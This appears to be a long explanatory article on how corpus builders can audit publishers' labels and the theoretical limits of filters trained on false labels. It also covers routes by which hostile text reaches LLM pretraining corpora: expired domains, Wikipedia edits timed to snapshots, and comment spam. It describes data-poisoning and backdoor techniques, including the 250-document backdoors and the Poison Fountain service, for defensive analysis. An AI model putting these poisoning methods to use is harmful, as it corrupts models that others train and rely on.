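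The paper's running example is a lender who looks at income, a credential and self-reported assets. A loan is worth 1 to the applicant, and the penalty for being caught is 1, so a caught applicant ends up 2 worse off than a successful one. Earning the credential honestly lowers the applicant's payoff by 0.6, while inflating the assets lowers it by 0.2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, inflating the assets lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. At 40% detection it lowers the payoff by 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant switches at 20% detection, where both options lower the payoff by 0.6.

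The gaming rent is the amount an applicant saves by cheating. Audits deter a fake when the probability of detection, multiplied by how much more success is worth than being caught, is at least as large as this rent. For the established site, the rent is the full $50 if it has no honest way to qualify. If it could buy the rights to the text for $30, the rent would fall to $30 and an audit rate of 3% would be enough. Cheaper licensing would therefore reduce the number of audits a builder needs.

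The main result is that the classifier affects the audit problem only through the rents it creates. Giving a label more weight makes it more tempting to fake, but the builder can offset this with audits and keep using the label. In one example, 40% of a lender's applicants are qualified, and the only available feature is one that unqualified applicants can easily fake. The lender can do no better than reject everyone without audits, but free and perfect audits let it accept all and only the qualified applicants.

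Audits cost money and are imperfect, so it may be best to tolerate some cheating. A uniform audit rate first deters the people with the most to lose, and deterring the rest can cost more than it is worth. On the web, the rest would include the owners of disposable domains. Publishers may also have several ways to cheat. If a filter favours both open licences and "human-written" marks, auditing only the licences may lead dishonest publishers to misuse the "human-written" mark instead. With a fixed audit budget, deciding which combination of labels to check is NP-hard in general.

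Ebrahimi and Franceschetti test these ideas only on simulated populations. In one simulation, 70,000 applicants face the same classifier and the same costs under two audit regimes. When audits detect 4% of fakes, many rejected applicants cheat. When audits detect 55% and penalties are more severe, applicants who can afford to improve honestly do so, and the rest give up. The simulated applicants follow the model's own rules, so the result illustrates the theory but doesn't show how real publishers would respond. Publishers would also have to know about the audits to be deterred by them, since people respond to the risk they believe they face.

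### Random checks miss rare attacks

Penalties won't deter some attackers, so the builder has to find their pages. Suppose a corpus of 1 billion documents contains 250 bad ones, which has been enough in experiments to plant hidden behaviour in models. A random check of 1 million documents has a 0.1% chance of including any given bad document, and so about a 22% chance (1 − 0.999^250) of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the builder would have to check about 12 million documents, and the reviewers would still have to recognise a bad document when they saw one.

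Random checks are much better at measuring common errors than rare ones. If 1% of licence labels are false, a random sample of 1,000 is usually enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

Checking random domains instead of random pages doesn't necessarily help. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains. Suppose an attacker has a domain with 250 pages, all bad. Checking one page on each of a million random domains has a 3% chance of reaching it. Checking a million random pages has an 11% chance, because a domain with more pages is more likely to come up.

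The advantage of working by domain is the larger penalty. If the builder removes only the bad page it finds, the attacker keeps the other 249. If it removes the whole domain, the attacker in the billion-document example has a 22% chance of losing all 250. If the mislabeling is worth $50 in total, that risk would deter an established site with $950 to lose, but not the owner of a $12 domain. The attacker could also put each page on a separate domain, which would cost $3,000 at $12 each but reduce the risk to any one domain to 0.1%.

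Builders also have to decide what counts as one publisher. The June archive covers more hosts (40.8 million) than registered domains, because one domain can contain many hosts, such as the separate blogs on a blogging service. If a builder bans a single blog, its owner can open another for free, but banning the service's whole domain punishes every other blogger on it.

Kandpal and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reviewing domains by hand before admitting them, so a false licence on an unreviewed site would gain its publisher nothing. This approach also excludes honest small sites, since the 1,000 domains they reviewed are only about 0.003% of the number in the June archive. A site that passes can also change its pages before the next crawl.

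### What an audit can establish

An auditor can see that a page carries a licence, and can often work out what the licence covers. The collection described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* records whether the licence mark was in the page's header, body or footer, which helps a reviewer spot a mark that applies only to an image or appears in an article that merely discusses Creative Commons. It is harder to check whether the publisher owns the work. Kandpal and colleagues say that finding every case of licence laundering is notoriously hard. They also warn that owners may have changed their licences since the team collected the text in late 2024, so an auditor who finds different terms today can't conclude that the original label was false.

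An auditor checking for AI authorship usually has only the text and a detector's result. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written text, the rate in the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues, and catches 80% of AI-generated text. A builder runs it on 100,000 pages labelled "human-written". If 1% of the labels are false, the detector flags about 800 mislabelled pages and 99 correctly labelled ones. If audits cut the share of false labels to 0.1%, it flags about 80 mislabelled pages and 100 correctly labelled ones. More than half of the flagged pages are then correctly labelled, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

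The case for heavy penalties depends on whether audits ever convict honest people. In the model by Das and colleagues, they never do, and a higher penalty never leaves the auditor worse off. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for wrongful convictions and find that accuracy is usually highest at the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, beyond which extra audits only hurt honest people.

For example, suppose one in ten audits of an honest publisher wrongly finds a lie, and each finding costs the publisher the $50 it gained from the label plus another $950. At a 5% audit rate, honest publishers lose an average of $5 each. Raising the rate to 20% deters no one else and increases that loss to $20. Above 50%, honest publishers lose more on average than they gain from the label, so they stop using it.

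Rare audits with heavy penalties can deter mislabeling as well as frequent audits with light ones. Auditing 5% of publishers with a $1,000 penalty deters a lie worth $50 to the publisher as well as auditing 50% with a $100 penalty. If one in ten audits of honest publishers wrongly finds a false label, the first policy takes $1,000 from one honest publisher in 200, and the second takes $100 from one in 20. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare audits and the heaviest penalty allowed, whereas a planner who counts that harm may prefer to audit more and punish less. A corpus builder is in much the same position as the company, because permanently banning a site after one finding reduces the number of reviewers it needs, while the publisher bears most of the harm if the finding is wrong.

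## How much can false labels corrupt a filter trained on them?

Audits leave some false labels in place, and these can mislead a classifier trained on the labels. The harm depends mainly on whether the errors are random or chosen by an adversary. With enough examples, a classifier can learn to make almost no mistakes even if a random 5% of the labels are wrong. If an adversary chooses which 5% are wrong, an ordinary classifier may misclassify 10% of pages however many examples it gets. Even a very low error rate gives little protection against someone who only needs to get a few hundred documents through the filter.

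### Learning from examples

Theorists study this problem with PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains it with a child who looks through a picture book while an adult says which pictures show a dog. For a corpus filter, the pictures are web pages, and the publishers who label them take the adult's place:

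1. Pages arrive at random from some distribution, which the builder doesn't need to know.
2. An unknown rule determines each page's correct label, such as "human-written" or "AI-generated".
3. The learner sees a sample of labelled pages and produces its own rule, called a hypothesis.
4. The error of the hypothesis is the chance that it misjudges a new page from the same distribution.

The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its error is below a chosen target, ε. The target allows some error because some kinds of page are so rare that the sample may not include them. Even then, the learner can't be guaranteed to meet the target every time, because the sample may happen to be unrepresentative.

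Most of the results below also assume that the rules the learner can choose from include the correct one. This assumption is doubtful for a label like "high quality", which careful readers disagree about.

The label noise rate, η, is the share of training examples that are wrong. (It has nothing to do with the η that Frankel and Kartik use for a website's quality.) Four models of noise matter most here:

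| Noise | What goes wrong | Publisher behaviour it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every label flips with the same probability, whatever the page | Careless mistakes that have nothing to do with the text |
| Class-conditional | Labels flip at one rate for one class and at another rate for the other | Publishers leave "AI-generated" off machine-written pages but rarely add it to human writing |
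| Malicious | Chance decides which examples an adversary may replace, and the adversary then chooses the new text and label | A network adds its own falsely labelled pages but can't touch anyone else's |
| Nasty | The adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace | Someone adds false pages and also gets chosen honest pages dropped, for instance by pasting canary strings into their comments |

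### Random errors average out

Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong at random. A perfect rule then disagrees with 5% of the labels. A rule that misjudges 10% of pages disagrees with 14% of them. In general, a rule with true error R disagrees with this share of the labels:

η + (1 − 2η)R

As long as η is below one half, a rule with a larger true error always has a larger expected disagreement with the labels. A builder can therefore pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, as if all the labels were correct. The noise only narrows the gaps in disagreement between good and bad rules, so the builder needs more examples to tell the rules apart.

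*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves that the number of examples sufficient to train a classifier grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the probability that a label is wrong. This factor is 1.23 at 5% noise and 25 at 40%. By the paper's formula, about 430,000 labelled pages at 5% noise, compared with 350,000 if every label is correct, are enough to choose among a million rules and get the error below 1% with 95% confidence.

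A liar who chooses the labels does no more harm than random noise if chance still decides which pages the liar may label. Diochnos presents a proof of this by the computer scientist Robert Sloan. Start from a sample in which every one of those labels is false, which is random noise. Each time the liar leaves a label correct instead, the perfect rule disagrees with one fewer label, and a bad rule disagrees with at most one fewer. The perfect rule therefore still has fewer disagreements than any bad rule. False labels become a serious problem only when the liar also writes the text or chooses the pages.

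### Errors in one direction

Missing "AI-generated" marks are closer to class-conditional noise, where the error rate depends on the true class. In their newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues found no disclosure in 96.5% of the articles checked by hand. False marks on human writing are presumably rare.

If a builder trains a classifier on these marks in the usual way, it will learn to call everything human. Let η₁ be the share of AI-written pages without a mark, and η₂ the share of human pages with a false one. A rule that misjudges AI-written pages making up a share *a* of the sample, and human pages making up a share *b*, has this many more disagreements than the correct rule, as a share of all labels:

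a(1 − 2η₁) + b(1 − 2η₂)

With η₁ at 96.5%, the first bracket is −0.93. Misjudging AI-written pages therefore makes the rule agree with more labels.

A builder who knows how often each kind of page is mislabeled can correct for it. If only 3.5% of AI-written pages are marked, there are about 28 unmarked ones for each marked one (96.5 divided by 3.5), so the builder gives marked pages a weight of more than 28 to outweigh them. Diochnos notes that theorists usually require only that the two mislabeling rates add up to less than 100%, so one of them may be well above 50%.

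This correction also counts each false mark 28 times, so an opponent of AI who falsely marks human essays would have far more influence over the classifier than an ordinary publisher.

The correction also assumes that publishers omit marks at the same rate on every kind of AI-written page. If careful writers disclose and content farms never do, the training data contains no marked examples of content-farm prose. The Massart noise model allows the error rate to vary from page to page, but each page's rate must stay below one half. A platform that labeled all its customers' pages "human-written" by default would break that condition, since every label on its AI-written pages would be false.

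### Why some errors are unavoidable under malicious noise

Kearns and Li showed in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that malicious noise limits how accurate a learner can be, however much data it has. They describe two situations that call for different rules but give the learner exactly the same examples, so it can't tell which rule is correct.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 training pages. An adversary supplied 50 of them (5%), and honest publishers supplied the other 950. Of those 950, 900 are articles that everyone agrees are human-written, and 50 are product reviews. The builder doesn't know whether people or machines write such reviews.

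- If people write them, the honest labels on the 50 reviews are "human-written". The adversary adds 50 similar reviews labelled "AI-generated".
- If machines write them, the honest labels are "AI-generated". The adversary adds 50 similar reviews labelled "human-written".

In both situations, the builder sees 900 articles, 50 reviews with one label and 50 with the other, so no method can tell the situations apart. A larger sample wouldn't help, because even a billion pages would have the same proportions. However the classifier labels reviews, it mislabels all of them in one of the two situations. Reviews make up 50 of the 950 honest pages, so its error there is 5.3%.

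For the general formula, let reviews make up a share ε of honest pages. The adversary needs as many false reviews as there are honest ones, so η = (1 − η)ε, which gives

η = ε / (1 + ε)

If the rate of malicious noise in the training data is ε/(1+ε) or higher, no ordinary classifier can guarantee an error below ε. To guarantee that fewer than 5% of pages are misjudged, a builder needs malicious noise below about 4.8%.

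### Two published limits, and why they differ

Some sources give the highest tolerable rate of malicious noise as ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the target error, and others give it as 2ε/(1 + 2ε). The first limit applies if the classifier must be deterministic, and the second applies if it can make random predictions. For a target error of 5%, the limits are 4.8% and 9.1%.

An ordinary, deterministic classifier gives a page the same answer every time, but a randomised one can call each review human-written with probability one half. In the example, it would misjudge about half the reviews in both situations, so its error would be 2.6% instead of 5.3%. To force the error back up to ε, the adversary has to dispute pages that make up 2ε of the honest ones. Replacing ε with 2ε in the formula gives the higher limit.

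Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, state that the higher limit replaces the lower one for randomised hypotheses. Kearns and Li were wrong about the lower limit when they remarked in passing that their results also covered randomised hypotheses.

A working filter could use this result without making new random choices each time it runs. Blanc (2026) points out in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a builder can make a randomised rule deterministic, with about the same error, if no single page accounts for much of the data. The builder makes the random choice once for each page and reuses the answer. After deduplication, few pages in a web corpus should appear often enough to prevent this.

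Randomising improves the builder's average result more than it stops an attacker. Half of the disputed pages still get in, so a publisher who wants 250 pages in the corpus could write roughly 500.

### When the adversary chooses which examples to change

Under nasty noise, an adversary can concentrate all the false labels where they do the most damage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training pages are reviews, all correctly labeled. If the adversary flips 51 of those labels, most reviews are mislabeled. A classifier that follows the majority will then misjudge every review, or 10% of all pages, although only 5.1% of the labels are false. Diochnos uses a similar construction to show that an adversary who can corrupt slightly more than ε/2 of the labels can push the error to at least ε.

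A deterministic classifier's best guaranteed error under nasty noise is 2η, where η is the noise rate. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) applies the malicious-noise limit of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the target error, to nasty noise as well. This limit holds because nasty noise is at least as hard as malicious noise, but it makes a deterministic classifier look almost twice as robust as it is. For a target error of 5%, such a classifier can tolerate only 2.5% nasty noise.

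Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, first published in November 2025, compare the two models for methods that run in a reasonable time. If the learner doesn't know the distribution of pages, any efficient method for malicious noise can become an efficient method for nasty noise. An error of ε under malicious noise becomes, within about 1%,

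ε(1 − η) + η

At 5% noise, the deterministic error rises from 5.3% to 10%, which is the lowest possible. The result is very different if the method only has to work for one known distribution. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, an efficient method can learn some problems despite malicious noise at some rate, but no efficient method can reach even 51% accuracy on them with nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. Such problems exist for any ratio between the two rates, however large. Blanc and colleagues designed these problems to demonstrate the gap, so they are weak evidence of how a real text classifier would perform.

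They also found that the gap is limited for methods that ignore contradictions, meaning that their result doesn't change if the same page is added to the sample twice with opposite labels. If such a method can cope with malicious noise at a given rate, an efficient method exists that can cope with nasty noise at nearly half that rate.

In April 2026, Blanc established the lowest error that randomised classifiers can achieve. Under malicious noise, it is half the lowest error for deterministic classifiers, and an efficient method reaches it with a reasonable number of examples. Under nasty noise, the same method reduces the error to about 1.5η, and no method that must work for every distribution can do better. If the adversary can change labels but not text, the lowest achievable error is η.

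A builder can also reduce the error to η under full nasty noise by collecting a trustworthy sample of pages, which don't need labels. The sample shows how common each kind of page really is, which the adversary can otherwise disguise by removing examples. Blanc doesn't have an efficient version of this method, and a fresh crawl wouldn't be a trustworthy sample if it already contained the adversary's pages.

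### What 5% false labels can do

The table shows the lowest error that a builder can guarantee in the worst case if 5% of the training examples are wrong and the builder has as many examples as it wants:

| Noise | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Class-conditional, after correcting for the two rates | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
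| Malicious | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty, labels only | 10% | 5% |
| Nasty, text and labels | 10% | 7.5% |

In a collection of a billion documents, error rates of 5.3% and 10% mean 53 million and 100 million wrong decisions. These are worst cases, in which the adversary knows which pages are in dispute and puts every false label on them. Someone trying to promote a single product would probably do much less damage.

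A practical method may not reach these limits, however. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, even for simple families of rules. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of a page, Shen describes an efficient method that tolerates malicious noise at a rate proportional to the target error. It works in rounds, each time giving less weight to outliers and refitting the classifier. The proof requires the honest data to follow a smooth, single-peaked distribution such as a bell curve, and web text may well not follow one. Without any such assumption, the tolerance that Shen cites from earlier work is inversely proportional to the number of features, and a text classifier can have thousands.

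### Publishers who label to steer the filter

In the noise models, the adversary wants the classifier to fail. Most publishers have narrower aims, and may label pages falsely to pull the filter towards their own view. Reshef Meir, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied this problem in a series of papers from 2008 onwards, under the name strategyproof classification. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by lying. The problem differs from strategic classification, where publishers change their pages to suit a fixed rule, because publishers change the training labels to alter the rule itself.

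Suppose a builder must either keep all machine-translated pages or drop them all, and follows the majority of labels. One publisher has five such pages and considers three acceptable. Another has four and considers none acceptable. If both label honestly, three labels favour keeping the pages and six favour dropping them, so the builder drops everything. The first publisher thinks this is wrong for three of its pages. If it instead labels all five acceptable, the count becomes five to four and the builder keeps everything. The first publisher now thinks the decision is wrong for only two of its pages, so it benefits from mislabelling. But by both publishers' honest opinions, the decision is now wrong for six of the nine pages instead of three.

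The builder can remove the incentive to exaggerate by counting all of a publisher's pages as votes for whichever option its labels favour overall. The first publisher then casts five votes for keeping the pages without exaggerating, but the decision is still wrong for six pages. In the worst case, this method makes three times as many errors as the best decision would.

The builder does better by picking one publisher at random, with odds proportional to each publisher's number of pages, and following that publisher's preference. The decision is then wrong for 4.7 of the nine pages on average. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that with carefully chosen odds, the expected number of errors is never more than twice the minimum, and that no strategyproof method can guarantee a lower multiple. They also extended the approach to larger families of rules, for cases where everyone labels the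 same pages. This fits a panel of reviewers better than publishers, who each label their own pages.

These methods only make publishers honest about their preferences. A propagandist who wants every page accepted can say so truthfully, and the builder learns nothing about the quality of the pages. Publishers can also gain influence by publishing more pages if votes are proportional to pages, or by registering more domains if each domain gets one vote.

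### Average error and chosen documents

All of these limits concern average error across all pages, but an attacker cares about particular documents. A filter that is wrong on 0.001% of a billion documents still makes 10,000 mistakes. Poisoning a model can take as few as 250 documents, so an attacker might need only a small fraction of those mistakes.

PAC learning is designed to let a hypothesis "ignore" extremely unlikely examples because, as Kearns and Li explain, they add negligible error. Those may be the examples that matter to a filter builder worried about poisoning.

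A filter's error rate would have to be below 0.000025% to rule out 250 mistakes in a billion documents. By Kearns and Li's formula, an ordinary classifier could guarantee this only if malicious noise affected fewer than one in four million training examples, so even one false example in a training set of a million pages would be too many.

An attacker can also corrupt a filter's behaviour on a small group of pages without changing its average accuracy much. Suppose a million training pages include 1,000 in a minority language, of which 400 are correctly labelled advertisements. An attacker adds 401 similar advertisements labelled as ordinary articles. These make up only 0.04% of the training set, but they outnumber the correctly labelled advertisements in that language. A test on 10,000 random pages with known labels would include only about four such advertisements on average, so the measured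 accuracy would hardly change.

The guarantees also assume that the filter will classify the same mix of pages it was trained on. Once the filter is trained, attackers can write new pages in a style that it misclassifies.

### Attacks on quality classifiers

An attacker who can write text that a quality classifier scores highly doesn't need to corrupt the classifier's training labels. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested this with the output of Poison Fountain, a service that sends crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. They checked 158 of the service's text documents by hand and found made-up facts, broken logic or other defects in 69.6% of them.

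They then scored the Poison Fountain text with the DCLM corpus's quality classifier, and 42.6% of it scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates the educational value of pages, also gave the poisoned text a higher average score (1.21) than text from FineWeb (1.14). The researchers suggest this is because most of the poisoned text reads like technical documentation.

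The complete DCLM pipeline kept only 0.1% of the poisoned text from Poison Fountain, but it also kept only 0.2% of the unfiltered crawl. According to Zhang and colleagues, most removals of the poisoned text came from a crude rule that most words in a document must contain a letter, which doesn't detect errors and removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Learned classifiers are better at catching incoherent text. DCLM's classifier removed much of the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in endless pages of Markov-chain nonsense.

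Filters often remove text that nobody has adapted to pass them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), 5.5% of the injected text that a crawler had captured survived a series of filters based on those for Dolma 3, another open corpus. One of the filters was a quality classifier with a separate threshold for each topic, but the 5.5% is the result of all the filters together, so it doesn't show how much text the classifier removed.

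Attackers who optimise their text against a quality rater can do far better, at least in fine-tuning, when developers adjust a trained model with a smaller dataset. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the optimised harmful samples survived a selection step that discarded 90% of the data. Pretraining filters usually use smaller, simpler classifiers than the language-model raters in that experiment, so the survival rate in pretraining could be quite different.

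## How does hostile text get into a web-scale corpus?

Hostile text can get into a training corpus even if no publisher attaches a false label. An attacker can buy an expired domain that people still trust, or post a comment on an honest publisher's page. The domain's old reputation or the publisher's honest label then applies to the attacker's text. Most hostile text never reaches the finished corpus, because crawlers don't save it or because text extraction and filtering remove it. Researchers have confirmed far more hostile text in crawls than in finished corpora.

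### Buying domains that a dataset still lists

Some datasets contain a list of web addresses instead of the material. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images, each with a caption from the page where the image appeared, and users download the images themselves. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

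Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to show how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. They checked which listed domains had expired and what registrars charged for them:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
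| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

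The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The buyer of a domain can't edit the captions, which stay in the published list, but this offers little protection because an attacker can choose which captions to exploit. In one experiment on a private copy of LAION-400M, researchers took ten harmless pictures and put each behind 1,000 entries that the dataset had marked as unsafe. They then trained a model on the altered dataset, and a safety filter that relied on the model classified about 90% of those pictures as unsafe. The unsafe marks described the original images and became false only because the researchers had swapped them.

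Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned a dataset by buying expired domains and found none. In CC-3M, only one of the larger domains had both a new owner and visibly different images, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Six of the datasets have since added hashes, so downloaders can reject any file that has changed. The check is optional, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. One reason is that the check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

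Text corpora such as FineWeb avoid this problem because their builders distribute the text itself. Someone who buys an expired domain today can change only what future crawls collect from it. The old site's labels normally disappear with its files, but the new owner can write new ones for free.

The buyer of a domain acquires the trust that other people have recorded elsewhere. Common Crawl gives priority to domains that many other sites link to, directly or indirectly, according to *Paper Summary* (Bakshi, 2024), a summary of a Mozilla Foundation report. Those links stay in place when a domain changes owners, and so does a dataset builder's approval. If Kandpal and colleagues kept using their list of 1,000 reviewed domains, a domain on it would stay approved under a new owner until someone checked it again.

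### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Model developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot captures a bad edit before they revert it, the edit stays in that copy. The snapshot software works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it will reach a particular article.

Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit history that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those languages were more vulnerable than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

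The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect IP bans and edit rate limits to keep a real attack below these figures. Even a few successful edits could still matter. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) points out that nearly every pretraining mix includes Wikipedia and that many builders give it extra weight. A malicious edit also gets Wikipedia's open licence, just as the public relations firm's paid edits did.

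### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't need to own a site or target a famous one. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach a training corpus. They call their method HalfLife. It multiplies the shares that pass three steps to get an inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on the web ends up in the final corpus:

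| Step | How the team measured it | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | Searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | Replaced real comments in saved pages with hostile ones and ran a standard extractor | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | Ran filters based on those for Dolma 3 | 5.5% |

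The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Of the two steps after a comment is posted, filtering removes far more. Crude rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages still left.

Researchers have planted backdoors in models using as few as 250 documents. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 hostile posts into the corpus. But most pages have no comments, and the attacker can skip those. About 4% of hostile posts on pages with comments would reach the corpus, so roughly 6,300 posts would be enough. An attacker who posted only on pages that pass the English filter might need about 2,600.

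Other obstacles push the number of posts an attacker needs back up. Graf and colleagues counted a page as open to injection if they detected comments on it, but in a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 23% let people post without an account. Moderators and spam filters would also delete many posts, and a crawler would have to visit the page while the comment was still there. If only one post in ten got past these obstacles, the attacker would need about 63,000 posts, which is still a small number for automated posting. If 3.4% of the 2.10 billion pages in Common Crawl's June 2026 archive have comments, that is about 71 million pages.

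The estimate depends on simulation and a single open pipeline. To avoid harming real websites, the team posted comments only on their own test sites, so they didn't measure how well real websites block bots. AI companies' private crawlers and filters may let through more or less than Common Crawl and the Dolma 3 filters do.

The wording of the hostile comments seems to matter little to these filters. Of the extracted pages, 7.2% survived filtering with their original comments and 5.5% with hostile ones. Having GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve survival. A likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, and a comment of about 40 words is usually a small part of one.

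Some builders now have a language model paraphrase pages before training, which makes the wording of hostile text matter more. Paraphrasing removes crude backdoors much better than it removes ordinary propaganda. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased poisoned pages, 65.3% of claims that one company was better than another survived. Trigger strings for a jailbreak, meant to make a model answer harmful requests, survived in only 6.7% of pages, and random characters survived in 1.2%.

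Advertisers can pay to place text on thousands of sites, but the team found no sign that this text reaches the corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that hide their content from the surrounding page, and none of the text in the page itself came from an advertiser.

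### Honest labels on pages with hostile comments

Comments are a problem for label-dependent filters because the publisher who labels the page doesn't write them. Suppose a cycling club puts an open licence on its route guides and labels its site "human-written". A bot then leaves a comment claiming that one brand of helmet fails in crashes. A filter that accepts the page because of either label also accepts the comment, even though the club applied both labels honestly. The club may not have the right to license what visitors write.

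Audits and penalties don't help much here. An auditor who checks the club's labels will find that they describe the club's own work accurately. If the builder bans the site anyway, the club loses its place in the corpus, while the bot's owner loses at most an account. The usual test of a label's credibility is whether the publisher would gain by lying, which is also falsely reassuring here because it doesn't cover visitors.

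Judging pages by their domain has the same weakness. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the marked pages, because such material also appears on mainstream sites.

### What the comments do to a model

Hostile text in the corpus matters only if it changes the model. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement when it favoured the promoted company than when the names were swapped. A model trained on clean text did so a little over half the time.

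The team measured the effect twice, before and after instruction tuning, the later training on example conversations that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The tuning data contained no poison. The figures below are for passages written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and give the increase over a clean model in percentage points:

| Model size | Poison as a share of training text | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
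|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The poison easily swayed the raw 1.3-billion-parameter model, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The rest could partly be chance, since the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. The effect on the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model disappeared (−0.3 points) when the passages had no markers such as "Q:" and "A:", which make poison easier to spot. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show how a commercial model would respond.

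This experiment also used much more poison than 250 comments would supply. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so even the lowest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering tests. Getting that many into the corpus would take about 260,000 posts on pages with comments. If the effect depends on the poison's share of the text, a trillion-token corpus would take about five million posts.

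### Publishers who serve poison on purpose

Some publishers knowingly feed bad text to crawlers. Poison Fountain, the service whose output Zhang and colleagues ran through quality classifiers, attracted press coverage in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Site owners take part by hiding links to the poisoned material in their pages or by forwarding crawlers' requests to the service. The claim that its members work for major American AI companies comes from an anonymous insider.

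The project appears to depend heavily on one person. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer wrote more than half of the posts on its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. The service generates new text for every request, so a builder can't recognise its output by comparing it with known copies.

Not much of this output has reached Common Crawl. The researchers searched Reddit for public addresses that served poisoned text or the endless nonsense pages of crawler traps, and found eight. They then downloaded everything that Common Crawl had saved from those addresses in the first half of 2026 and checked the contents:

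| Source | Pages saved | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a crawler trap | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own crawler trap | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |

Common Crawl captured three sources, all run by the tools' developers. It had no record of an independent site using Poison Fountain, which was one of the other five addresses. But the search covered only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more.

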